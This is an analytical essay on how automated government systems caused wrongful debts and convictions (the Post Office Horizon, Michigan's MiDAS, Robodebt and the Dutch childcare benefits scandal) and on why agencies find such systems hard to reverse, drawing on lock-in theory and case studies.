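|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Horizon's balance and the cash in the branch | An apparent shortfall |
| Contract action | The shortfall | A demand for repayment, suspension, dismissal or a civil claim |
| Prosecution | The shortfall and the signed branch accounts | Charges of theft, fraud or false accounting |
| Conviction | Horizon's records, and often a guilty plea | A criminal record and sometimes prison |

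The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally treated any shortfall as theirs to repay. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He represented himself and lost in the High Court in 2007. The judge also ordered him to pay legal costs of about £321,000, and he then went bankrupt.

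Horizon's errors also produced evidence of crime. A branch had to declare balanced accounts before it could begin a new trading period. Some subpostmasters who could not pay the shortfall Horizon showed declared cash that did not exist, which is false accounting. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, and some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting so that it would drop a theft charge. The plea then looked to a later court like independent confirmation of the shortfall.

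English law made the computer evidence difficult to contest. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, advised that it was impractical for modern systems. Courts then applied a common law presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable.

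The presumption that a computer was working correctly saves time when nobody has a reason to doubt the machine. It worked badly for subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that could have rebutted it. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more data before her trial in 2010. The court let the case go ahead, a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

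In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office soon largely stopped prosecuting, but the earlier convictions stood. In December 2019, ruling on a claim by 555 people led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The ruling did not clear anyone, because a civil judgment cannot quash a criminal conviction. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. By the start of 2024, courts had overturned only about a hundred of the more than 900 convictions. Many people had not appealed, some because they could not face another court.

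A television drama then made the scandal a national political issue, and Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024. The Act quashed all convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without anyone having to apply. The conviction had to be for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. The person had to have worked in a post office that was using Horizon at the time, and the prosecutor had to be one listed in the Act. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

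Critics objected that politicians were overruling courts and that the Act would probably clear some guilty people. Ministers accepted that risk because individual appeals would have taken years and the Post Office's conduct had made much of the evidence unreliable. The Act still treated the Court of Appeal's rejections as final. It excluded people whose appeals that court had already rejected, so someone who had appealed and lost could be worse off than someone who had never appealed.

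Quashing a conviction does not repay debts or rebuild a business, so people whose convictions the Act quashed can also accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. Other schemes cover subpostmasters who repaid false shortfalls without being convicted. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people across the schemes. In July 2025, the first volume of the public inquiry's final report criticised delays and recommended free legal advice for people in the largest scheme, many of whom had been considering offers without a lawyer.

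Changing the presumption has taken longer than quashing the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. It wanted to exclude routine items such as text messages and breathalyser readings, because requiring proof of reliability for every one could bring back the difficulties that led to the repeal. The distinction is harder to draw for a system like Horizon, which looked like an ordinary till to its users.

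## Why public agencies find it costly to turn back

An agency may keep a faulty system even when no deadline or court prevents it from changing course. Each year, more staff are trained on the system, more databases are connected to it and more downstream decisions rely on it, so leaving it may cost more than it did the year before.

### Arthur's adoption model

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how increasing returns can make an inferior option win. In his model, users choose one at a time between two technologies, and the payoff from each technology rises with the number of people already using it. Hila gives three reasons for the rise: users learn from experience, a shared technology is more useful to each of them, and larger volumes lower its cost.

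Suppose ten agencies choose in turn between two case-management programs. An agency that shares its program with n others gets a yearly benefit of

program A: 10 + n

program B: 4 + 3n.

The first agency would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so it chooses A. The second would get 11 from A, because A already has a user, and still 4 from B. A's advantage grows with every choice, so all ten agencies end up with A. Each then gets 19 a year, but would get 31 if all ten used B.

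No agency can fix this alone, because an agency that moves to B by itself sees its payoff drop from 19 to 4. If agencies move one at a time, each of the first four gets less at the moment it moves than it would by staying. The fifth gets 16 by moving instead of 15 by staying, and the rest then want to follow. A ministry could therefore get all ten to move by compensating the first four.

Arthur also modeled users who choose in random order. Suppose that in a long line of agencies, half prefer program A by 3 points and half prefer program B by 3 points, and each existing user of a program adds 1 point to its payoff. Agencies follow their own preference until one program leads by four users. After that, every agency chooses the leader, even if it prefers the other program. The lead reaches four after 16 choices on average, and either program is equally likely to win. The winner's share of users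 then approaches 100%, whereas the share of red balls in a Pólya urn can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Is politics more prone to lock-in than markets?

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that political arrangements are hard to reverse. Laws bind everyone, so people cannot opt out and instead arrange their lives around them. The benefit of a political choice also depends heavily on what others do, so it is risky to be the first to abandon an arrangement. People who gain power early can use it to change the rules in their favour. And because politics has no measure as simple as profit, it is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed or who is to blame.

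Pierson also thought the forces that correct mistakes were weaker in government than in markets. A shop with bad software may lose customers to a rival, but a claimant cannot take her claim to a competing benefits office. A minister who replaces a system faces the cost and disruption now, while the benefits may come under a successor. Constitutions and parliamentary procedures are also designed to make many rules hard to change, so that people can rely on them.

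However, a legislature can move everyone at once, which no firm in Arthur's model can do. The UK Parliament did this when it quashed the Horizon convictions without waiting for individual appeals.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that many supposed lock-ins did not involve an inferior option. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, which allegedly survived only because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a US Navy study in which the layout's inventor, August Dvorak, had probably taken part. A later government experiment with better controls found no good reason to retrain typists on Dvorak.

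Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that a choice can look bad in hindsight even if nobody could have known better at the time. Even then, keeping it may be sensible. A new program that costs €80 million and saves €5 million a year takes 16 years to pay for itself, so an agency may be right to stay with the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis counted lock-in as a real economic failure only where people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of changing, and they doubted that this happened often.

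Their objection is a good reason to distrust complaints about old government software that mention only its age. It is weaker when a system produces unlawful decisions. The agency pays for a replacement, but much of the harm from the errors falls on people outside the agency, so a comparison based on the agency's own accounts can favour keeping a system that does more harm than good.

### What raises the cost of change

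Managers can rewrite an internal guideline quickly, but a rule in a statute stays until the legislature changes it or a sunset clause makes it expire. Illinois has such a law for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes how the state assigns recipients to a health plan. An algorithm selects the plan, the state treats a recipient's silence as consent, and the choice becomes fixed after a 90-day window. The arrangement covers about 80% of the state's Medicaid recipients. A statute can also protect help from cuts. Washington State passed laws in 2018 and 2022 to support young people leaving foster care, and the second added funding.

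Software is another obstacle, especially when nobody is sure what a change will break. Van Eck found that Dutch agencies hold back from reviewing past decisions for this reason. Michigan replaced a 30-year-old mainframe for unemployment insurance in 2013, and officials later would not say whether faulty data from the old machine had caused false fraud findings, according to Government Technology. The replacement also aged, and Bridge Michigan reported that an audit of pandemic payments found the agency had acknowledged a need to reconfigure it but had not followed up. Money or priorities may have contributed to the delay as much as fear of breaking the code.

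An agency that depends on a supplier may need the supplier's agreement to stop. Indiana hired IBM to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits, and thousands of people lost benefits or failed to get them. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contract bound the state even though the system did not work as promised. The state and IBM sued each other in a long and expensive dispute. Trade secrecy can make dependence worse because the agency cannot inspect what it has bought. Los Angeles County avoided this dependence by dropping a child welfare risk score after a pilot in which officials could not see how each variable affected a family's score.

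Staff can lose the ability to do the work by hand. Once a computer made the decisions at the Dutch student grant agency, for example, new recruits had little chance to learn how to judge an application. Direct evidence that missing skills have kept a faulty system running is hard to find. Michigan's experience is slight evidence against the idea, because the state restored human checks on fraud findings within two years.

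Finally, a government may already have budgeted for the savings, as Australia did with Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme. If a ministry has budgeted for €100 million a year from recovered debts, cancelling the scheme leaves a gap of that size, even if half of the debts are false and the government would eventually have to refund them.

### Dedyaev's institutional ratchet

Increasing returns explain why a system stays where it is, but not why it would move in one direction. Dedyaev argues that welfare systems drift from support towards control. He uses "support" to mean that the state bears the consequences of the system's mistakes, and "control" to mean that recipients do.

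Dedyaev compared six US systems: unemployment fraud detection in New York and Michigan, Medicaid plan assignment in Illinois, homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County, the child welfare score in Allegheny County, and the foster care programme in Washington State. The last three use statistical risk scores. He coded six parameters for each system at two or three dates, which gave 84 codes based on 52 documents.

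| Parameter | What Dedyaev coded |
|---|---|
| Function | Whether the system does what its sponsors declared |
| Appeals | A scale from absent or merely formal (0) to effective, with the state bearing the cost of errors (3) |
| Legal basis | Internal practice (0), regulation (1), or a statute that ties entitlements to the algorithm (2) |
| Human oversight | Absent or nominal (0), after the output (1), or at the input stage, with the system supporting a human decision (2) |
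| Main performance measure | Money saved and violations found, people helped and harm prevented, or a mixture |
| Cost of false positives | Whether the state, the recipient or both pay when the system wrongly flags someone |

In Dedyaev's account of the institutional ratchet, ordinary budget and political pressures move systems towards control, and only a court, a new law or a public scandal moves them back. He later narrows the claim to systems that can impose sanctions, that have no meaningful human oversight or have it only after the output, and that become more deeply embedded in law over time.

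One explanation is that savings are easier to count than prevented harm. New York's labour department publicly presented it as an achievement that it had prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud. When state auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed to check it.

It is harder to show that a programme prevents harm, because this requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a homelessness prevention programme still become homeless, that figure alone doesn't show the programme's effect. It has to be compared with the figure for a similar group that received no help. If 90 out of 1,000 people in that group become homeless, the programme has prevented about 40 cases.

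Los Angeles County set up such a comparison. Its system uses data from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, and staff offer those people help. Homelessness was politically sensitive in California, where the state had spent $24 billion on it in five years while the number of homeless people kept rising. Dedyaev therefore expected pressure towards control, yet none of the six parameters moved that way in four years. He attributes this to the programme's design. A wrong prediction may give someone unnecessary help but cannot take a benefit away. The prediction does not count as a decision, no statute ties anyone's rights to it, and researchers evaluate the programme continuously.

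This case makes the explanation more convincing, because it suggests that agencies can learn to count prevented harm if they invest in doing so. But the main experimental results from Los Angeles are still unpublished, so Dedyaev treats some of his codes for the county as preliminary.

The study has other limits. Dedyaev did all the coding himself, and although he published his codebook, nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. Three of the six cases moved towards control, but he chose each case for the part of the mechanism it could show, so they cannot establish how common drift is. He also had more documents on systems that caused open conflict, and may have missed quieter changes.

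Dedyaev writes that nine years of outside pressure changed none of Allegheny's six parameters, but he also reports that the county began to emphasise support in its public performance measures, which are one of the six. He describes both unemployment systems as products of the pandemic when he considers whether crises cause drift, although Michigan's dates from 2013. Most importantly, his claim that going back is very costly is based on Michigan alone.

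### How MiDAS produced fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to collect unemployment taxes from employers and pay benefits. Its goals included better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

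The system's rule-based fraud check compared claimants' reports with other records, such as wages reported by employers, and treated a discrepancy as possible fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against the system's suppliers and state officials, claimants alleged that the program spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. Under this method, someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks when she had truthfully reported no pay.

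The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022, said the questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected them and went only to their online agency account, with no letter or e-mail to alert them. The court accepted these allegations as true in order to decide whether the case could go ahead, so they are not findings of fact.

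Someone who had gone back to work had little reason to log in. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the program also searched claims from as far back as 2007. People might therefore have had to explain pay and dates from six years earlier. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed fines automatically.

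A fraud finding set off several more decisions. The agency demanded the benefits back, added a penalty of up to four times the amount and charged interest. If the claimant did not pay, the agency took money from her wages and tax refunds. A supposed overpayment of $4,000 could therefore become a debt of $20,000 before interest.

In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant in the Michigan case, in two notices that he owed $19,910. He objected in time through the agency's website. The agency passed his objection to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, while the matter was still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. On 30 September, three weeks after he sued, it declared its findings "null and void" and then returned the money.

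Teddy Broe missed the deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. By the time he wrote to the agency in April 2015, he owed more than $8,000. The agency took his tax refunds in May and rejected his appeal as late. It reversed its decision in November, after the lawsuit had begun. Both men got their money back, but the agency had started collecting before it properly examined whether they owed anything.

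### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a review by the agency and the US Department of Labor, described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. Reviewers looked at 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

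The 93% applies only to the cases they reviewed. Even if every other finding was correct, 39% of the full 53,633 were wrong. The state auditor published a similar figure for appeals in February 2016. Only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). As with the British benefit appeals, this is not an error rate for all decisions.

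The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the same number for all the people the state accused through MiDAS. The number wrongly accused may therefore be somewhat lower, but it is clearly in the tens of thousands.

### Two lawsuits and the "nine years"

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human review in August 2015. Redden and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. Government Technology reported that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year earlier.

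That federal lawsuit, *Zynda*, involved the United Auto Workers union, a legal aid centre and several people accused of fraud. The state settled it on 2 February 2017 (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017) and agreed to reform how it identified fraud. That year, the legislature required the agency to make fraud determinations manually.

The agency kept collecting old debts after the settlement. The next day, it took another $196.36 from Jason Doss, who lived near Detroit and insisted that he had done nothing wrong. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had already taken more than $14,000 from his wages and was still demanding nearly $70,000, mostly as a penalty.

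Bauserman's case was about compensation and took much longer. The state first argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Court of Appeals agreed in 2017, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the first seizure of a person's property. Under that rule, Bauserman and Broe had sued in time, but a third claimant, Karl Williams, had not.

The state then argued that the claimants could not seek money for a breach of the state constitution because the unemployment statute gave them other remedies. In July 2022 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, four to three. The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for such a breach unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another remedy is adequate. The dissenting justices thought the legislature should decide whether to allow such claims, or that the court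 should have kept an older, stricter test. After almost seven years, the courts had decided only that the case could proceed.

The parties announced a $20 million settlement three months later. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the agency had seized on or after 9 March 2015, exactly six months before Bauserman sued. An earlier seizure alone did not make someone eligible, however obvious the error.

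Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started the automated findings with the nine years it took to reverse them. That figure could differ depending on which dates are used to measure it.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings begin, October 2013 | Findings without human review end, August 2015 | 1.9 |
| Automated findings begin, October 2013 | *Zynda* settlement, February 2017 | 3.3 |
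| Bauserman sues, September 2015 | Settlement announced, October 2022 | 7.1 |
| Bauserman sues, September 2015 | Settlement approved, January 2024 | 8.4 |
| Automated findings begin, October 2013 | Settlement approved, January 2024 | 10.3 |

The events that Dedyaev lists span seven years, from 2017 to 2024. His figure would fit the period from the first automated findings to the announcement of the settlement, but the practice was still running for almost two years of that period. The Ford School's "nearly 9 years" is closer, because it refers to how long people waited for compensation. Turning off the automatic findings required outside pressure and took less than two years, but repairing the damage took most of the following decade.

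MiDAS stayed in use, with people checking its fraud findings. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still working out the requirements for a replacement, which it expected to be fully functional in 2025.

By then, auditors were criticising the agency for being too lenient. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that it had calculated penalties too low at least half the time and may have missed $840 million as a result, partly because it had programmed its fraud software incorrectly. Another audit estimated that it had paid $10.2 billion to ineligible or potentially ineligible people. An agency has good reason to prevent losses this serious. The audits also illustrate Dedyaev's point about counting, since auditors could put a dollar figure on missing penalties much more easily than on the false accusations that human review had prevented.

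### How rare is reversal?

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled, many more than one would expect if agencies hardly ever turned back. The relevant cases for lock-in are the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use. Of the other cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums adopted before use, many of them on facial recognition, and 12 were systems that ended during development or after a pilot.

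Court cases or government reviews contributed to 18 of those 31 cancellations, and critical media coverage to 17. Some cancellations involved both, so anywhere from zero to 13 involved neither. This fits Dedyaev's view that agencies usually need outside pressure, but it does not prove that they always do. Across all 61 cases, the most common factor was an agency's or government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31.

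The German state of Baden-Württemberg is a possible counterexample. It spent four years testing PRECOBS, a program that forecasts burglaries from patterns in past ones. It asked outside researchers to evaluate the program and then decided not to continue. Stopping did not require a successful lawsuit or a new law. But the state had treated the program as a trial from the start, so the police had less to undo than Michigan did. This example also concerns policing, whereas Dedyaev's claim is about welfare.

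The study found 31 cancellations, but nobody can calculate a cancellation rate from them because most governments keep no public register of the systems they use. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching published material, so they probably missed programs that an agency retired quietly. Missing them would make outside pressure look more necessary for cancellation than it is. On the other hand, the study also omits agencies that keep a faulty system without attracting attention.

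The study also counts MiDAS as cancelled because the agency stopped using it for automated fraud assessments. By that measure, Michigan turned back in 2015, when it had not yet reviewed most of the fraud findings and was still garnishing wages to collect the debts.

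## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, step by step

Australia and the Netherlands each ran a welfare chain that, like Michigan's MiDAS, kept producing debts that officials had good reason to know were unjust. In Australia, a rule-based program calculated false debts from correct income figures. The Netherlands used a statistical score to help choose which families to investigate, but officials and judges made most of the decisions that ruined them.

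### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office receives yearly totals from employers. Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging. A program at the Department of Human Services, the agency that paid benefits, spread the tax office's figure evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Justice Beach describes the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

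Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. Under a simplified income test, she may earn A$100 a fortnight without affecting her benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The program divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights of the year and assigns A$1,000 of earnings to each.

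| While she was on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

The department paid her A$7,150, so the program finds that she owes A$5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

A woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year would have the same yearly total. If she had also reported no income while on benefit, she really would owe A$5,850. The two women's yearly totals do not show which of them owes the debt. Averaging can also understate a debt. A man who earned the whole A$26,000 while on benefit and reported none of it would owe all A$7,150.

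The tax office's figure was correct in each case and a sound basis for a tax bill. The problem arose when another agency used it for a different purpose, as with the Dutch official income figure. The law required the department to use the income people had actually earned or received in each fortnight. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, notes the finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act.

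| Link | Input | Who or what decided | Result | Chance to correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax record | Employers' reports | Tax office | A correct yearly income | No error yet |
| Averaging | Yearly income and the person's own reports | Rule-based program | A supposed discrepancy | Staff could have asked employers when they paid the wages |
| Letter | The discrepancy | The program, unless the person explained it | A debt | The person could send payslips, if she received the letter and still had them |
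| Recovery | The debt | The department and private collectors | Deductions from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts | The person could dispute the debt |
| Review | The debt and any new evidence | Department staff, then a tribunal | A decision about one debt | A win did not change the averaging rule |

### From the letter to the debt collector

Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a discrepancy could use the department's legal powers to get payroll records from an employer. Under the new scheme, the benefit recipient had to explain the discrepancy. If she did not, the department decided she owed a debt, even though it had no evidence of her income in any particular fortnight.

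This reversed the burden of proof, which was often hard to meet. The letters could concern jobs that people had left years earlier, but the department had advised claimants to keep their payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. A former employer might have closed or might not reply.

In 2016 Australia's Parliament made old debts easier to pursue by removing a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. Time limits had blocked many of the British and Dutch claimants who wanted to correct an official error, whereas the Australian limit would have protected people from the state.

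The department could also add a 10% penalty when it decided that someone had no good excuse for failing to provide income information. An early version of the online system added the penalty automatically unless the person gave a reason. In the example, the penalty would increase the debt by A$585 to A$6,435. The false income figure would therefore support a second false conclusion, that she had withheld information.

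If she did not pay, the department could pass the debt to a private collection agency, and some people first learned of their debt from a collector. The agency worked from the amount the department gave it, with no payslips to check and no say in whether the debt was valid. The department could also take money from later benefits or from a tax refund, so the tax system could help collect a debt that the tax office's data had helped create.

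According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These payments are weak evidence that the debts were real. Some people may have paid because they trusted the calculation or could not face a dispute, and the government may have taken money from others without their agreement.

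### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its lawyers about the idea. They replied that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the passages of the Royal Commission's report that Beach quotes. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would require new legislation. On 20 February he agreed that they should develop the plan.

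By 3 March the Cabinet proposal stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. The government included the scheme in its May budget as the main part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

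After the department expanded the scheme in late 2016, thousands of people complained publicly about false debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. The commission found that human services minister Alan Tudge instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

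The department also lost cases in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review a debt on its merits. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It carried out the rulings for the people concerned but continued to average everyone else's income.

An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. The tribunal did not normally publish its first-level rulings, so a person with the same problem was unlikely to learn that someone else had won. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing first-level rulings that include significant conclusions of law. A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) argues that this form of review failed because the government "gamed it", and estimates that tribunals corrected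 only 0.05% of robodebts.

In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging could not support these debts. The department never asked the firm to finalise the opinion. The Royal Commission recommended that departments finalise draft opinions within three months or record why they have not.

Two women then took the government to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. After Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt and dropped it, which left the court without a debt to rule on. Deanna Amato sued a few months later over a debt of about A$2,750. The government had already taken her tax refund to recover it.

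In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. On 19 November the government stopped creating debts this way and the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. Eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The scheme had continued for almost five years after the first legal warning and more than two and a half years after its problems became widely known.

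### Two settlements for Robodebt

In 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. The refunds did not compensate people for the time they had been without their money. Under the class action settlement Justice Bernard Murphy approved in June 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

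Murphy thought the flaw in averaging should have been obvious because many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports his remark that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. As in the Horizon cases, the organisation responsible for the error had held much of the evidence. In September 2024 two members of the class action applied to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to bring a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official acted unlawfully and knew, or did not care, that the act was unlawful and likely to cause harm.

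The parties settled again in 2025. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the main orders of 2021, with both sides' consent, and approved the new agreement. He thought the government would clearly have been responsible for its officials' conduct, but no trial decided what each official had known. The case shows that a court can reopen a matter that looked closed, though here it took a public inquiry, new evidence and the government's agreement.

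The second settlement could cost the government A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving loss. Most others with an unlawful debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Bereaved people may also claim if a robodebt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

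People had to register for the new settlement, unlike in 2021. About 116,000 did so according to Beach, or about 125,000 according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. Either figure is less than 30% of the people who received unlawful debts. One objector to the settlement warned that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

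Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, stated in October 2026 on its page *New robodebt class action settlement* that fixed payments should arrive between that month and March 2027. Payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

### How Dutch parents came under suspicion

Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare. Parents estimate their income and hours of care. The Benefits Office pays a monthly advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so parents may have to repay money even if they estimated honestly. At the time of the scandal, the Benefits Office was part of the tax administration.

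In 2013, after news that organised gangs had defrauded the benefits system, politicians demanded stricter checks. That year the Benefits Office introduced a risk classification model, a statistical program that compared applications with earlier ones that staff had found correct or incorrect. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but did not see why they had scored high and so could not easily tell whether the reasons made sense.

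For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. If staff examined some groups more closely, they would find more mistakes in those groups' applications, and the model could learn from the results. Predictive policing has the same feedback problem, though it is unclear how much this feedback changed the model's scores in the benefits case.

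The model was only one way an investigation could start. An anti-fraud team called CAF examined childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects too. In 2014 the Benefits Office stopped payments to about 300 families who had used an agency in Eindhoven, before looking at each family's case.

Families under suspicion had to prove they were entitled to the benefit. The office might ask for contracts, invoices, timesheets and bank statements covering several years. If it recorded that a parent had not replied, it could set the benefit for that year to zero. Some parents insisted that they had replied and that the office had lost their papers.

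The criteria that the government now uses to recognise victims give a good idea of how officials behaved. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for redress, listed five in a letter that she signed as Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026). An official may have:

- stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- asked for too wide a range of documents
- carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation
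- failed to ask again when information was missing
- refused or reduced the benefit because of the slightest irregularity.

A computer score may have brought the file to an official's desk, but none of these actions required a computer.

### A small shortfall and a whole year's benefit

The next decision multiplied the harm. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, and the parents are entitled to a benefit of €10,000 and must pay the other €2,000. They can prove paying only €1,500 of their share. Including the benefit, they have paid €11,500. A proportional benefit would be 10/12 of that, or €9,583, so they should repay €417.

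The Benefits Office instead held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost were not entitled to any benefit for that year. It would demand the whole €10,000, 24 times as much. The money had usually gone to the childminder already, so the parents could not simply hand it back.

People who owed the Benefits Office money could normally get a repayment plan based on their means. If a couple owed €10,000 and could spare €100 a month, they might pay €2,400 over two years, after which the office would stop collecting the rest. But the office refused such plans to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence, so a couple given this label would owe the full €10,000. It often applied the label without properly investigating what the parents had known or intended.

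The label recorded a judgment about the past, and it limited what every later official could do. A debt adviser or a collection officer might see that the family could not pay and still be unable to offer the usual payment plan. The office could also deduct the debt from the family's other allowances, which left too little for rent or health insurance.

The District Court of The Hague ruled on one such family's case in November 2026. The details come from *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on De Dagelijkse Standaard, an opinionated Dutch news site. Over eight benefit years, the Benefits Office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother of three, although it was entitled to part of that sum. It deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare allowances. In 2017 it began seizing her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross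 monthly salary of about €3,718, and the seizure lasted until 2022. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute.

The mother eventually received €197,092 in compensation and said it all went on debts. Her children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The court held that the state was also liable to the children because it could have foreseen the "snowball effect" on the family and had given too little weight to their interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own claims.

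### How the courts accepted the strict reading

Parents could object to the Benefits Office, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. For years the Council accepted that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost were entitled to nothing, and that the office had to recover the whole amount, however severe the consequences.

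The district courts generally followed the Council of State. This resembles a cascade, but the lower courts followed because they could expect the Council of State to overturn any judgment that rejected the strict reading, even if they doubted that reading themselves. Each new ruling also gave the Benefits Office another reason to believe it was applying the law correctly, so appeals made the early choice more secure.

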